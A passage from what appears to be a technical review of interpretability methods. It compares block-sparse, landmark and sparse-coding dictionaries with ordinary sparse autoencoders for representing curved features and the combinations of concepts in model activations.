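The most direct response to curved features is to give each concept several directions. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) proposes dictionaries that group directions into blocks, with few blocks active at once. A circle then needs only one block of two directions. In work on three image models, Shi and colleagues report that blocks described the activations more compactly than single directions did, and that moving within a block changed the generated images. Blocks should reduce tiling, but a block is still flat. It contains the circle's centre as well as the circle, so it can't show where the model's activations lie.

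A dictionary can also use landmark points instead of directions and rebuild each activation as a weighted average of a few of them. This suits a single curve, but Bhalla and colleagues prove that it can't separate concepts that add together. A landmark dictionary needs 70 entries to cover every combination of seven days and ten temperatures, whereas an additive one could use 17. On Llama-3.1-8B, one landmark method explained 62% of the variance, compared with about 85% or more for ordinary SAEs.

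*Stop Probing, Start Coding* keeps the SAE's directions but replaces its encoder with a search for the best sparse coefficients for each activation. Probes on these coefficients were more accurate than probes on SAE coefficients or raw activations, although the paper includes a corrigendum to its results. If the improvement holds up, some of the SAEs' shortfall comes from their simple encoder rather than from the assumption that features are directions.

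Training an SAE to preserve the model's output keeps it from using entries on directions that don't affect that output, but Shi and colleagues note that dictionaries trained only for this purpose varied between seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues reduced seed dependence by collecting the entries that reappeared most often across many runs and briefly retraining them as a new dictionary. The new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable entries. However, this method requires training several SAEs to get one, and the result is still a dictionary of single directions.
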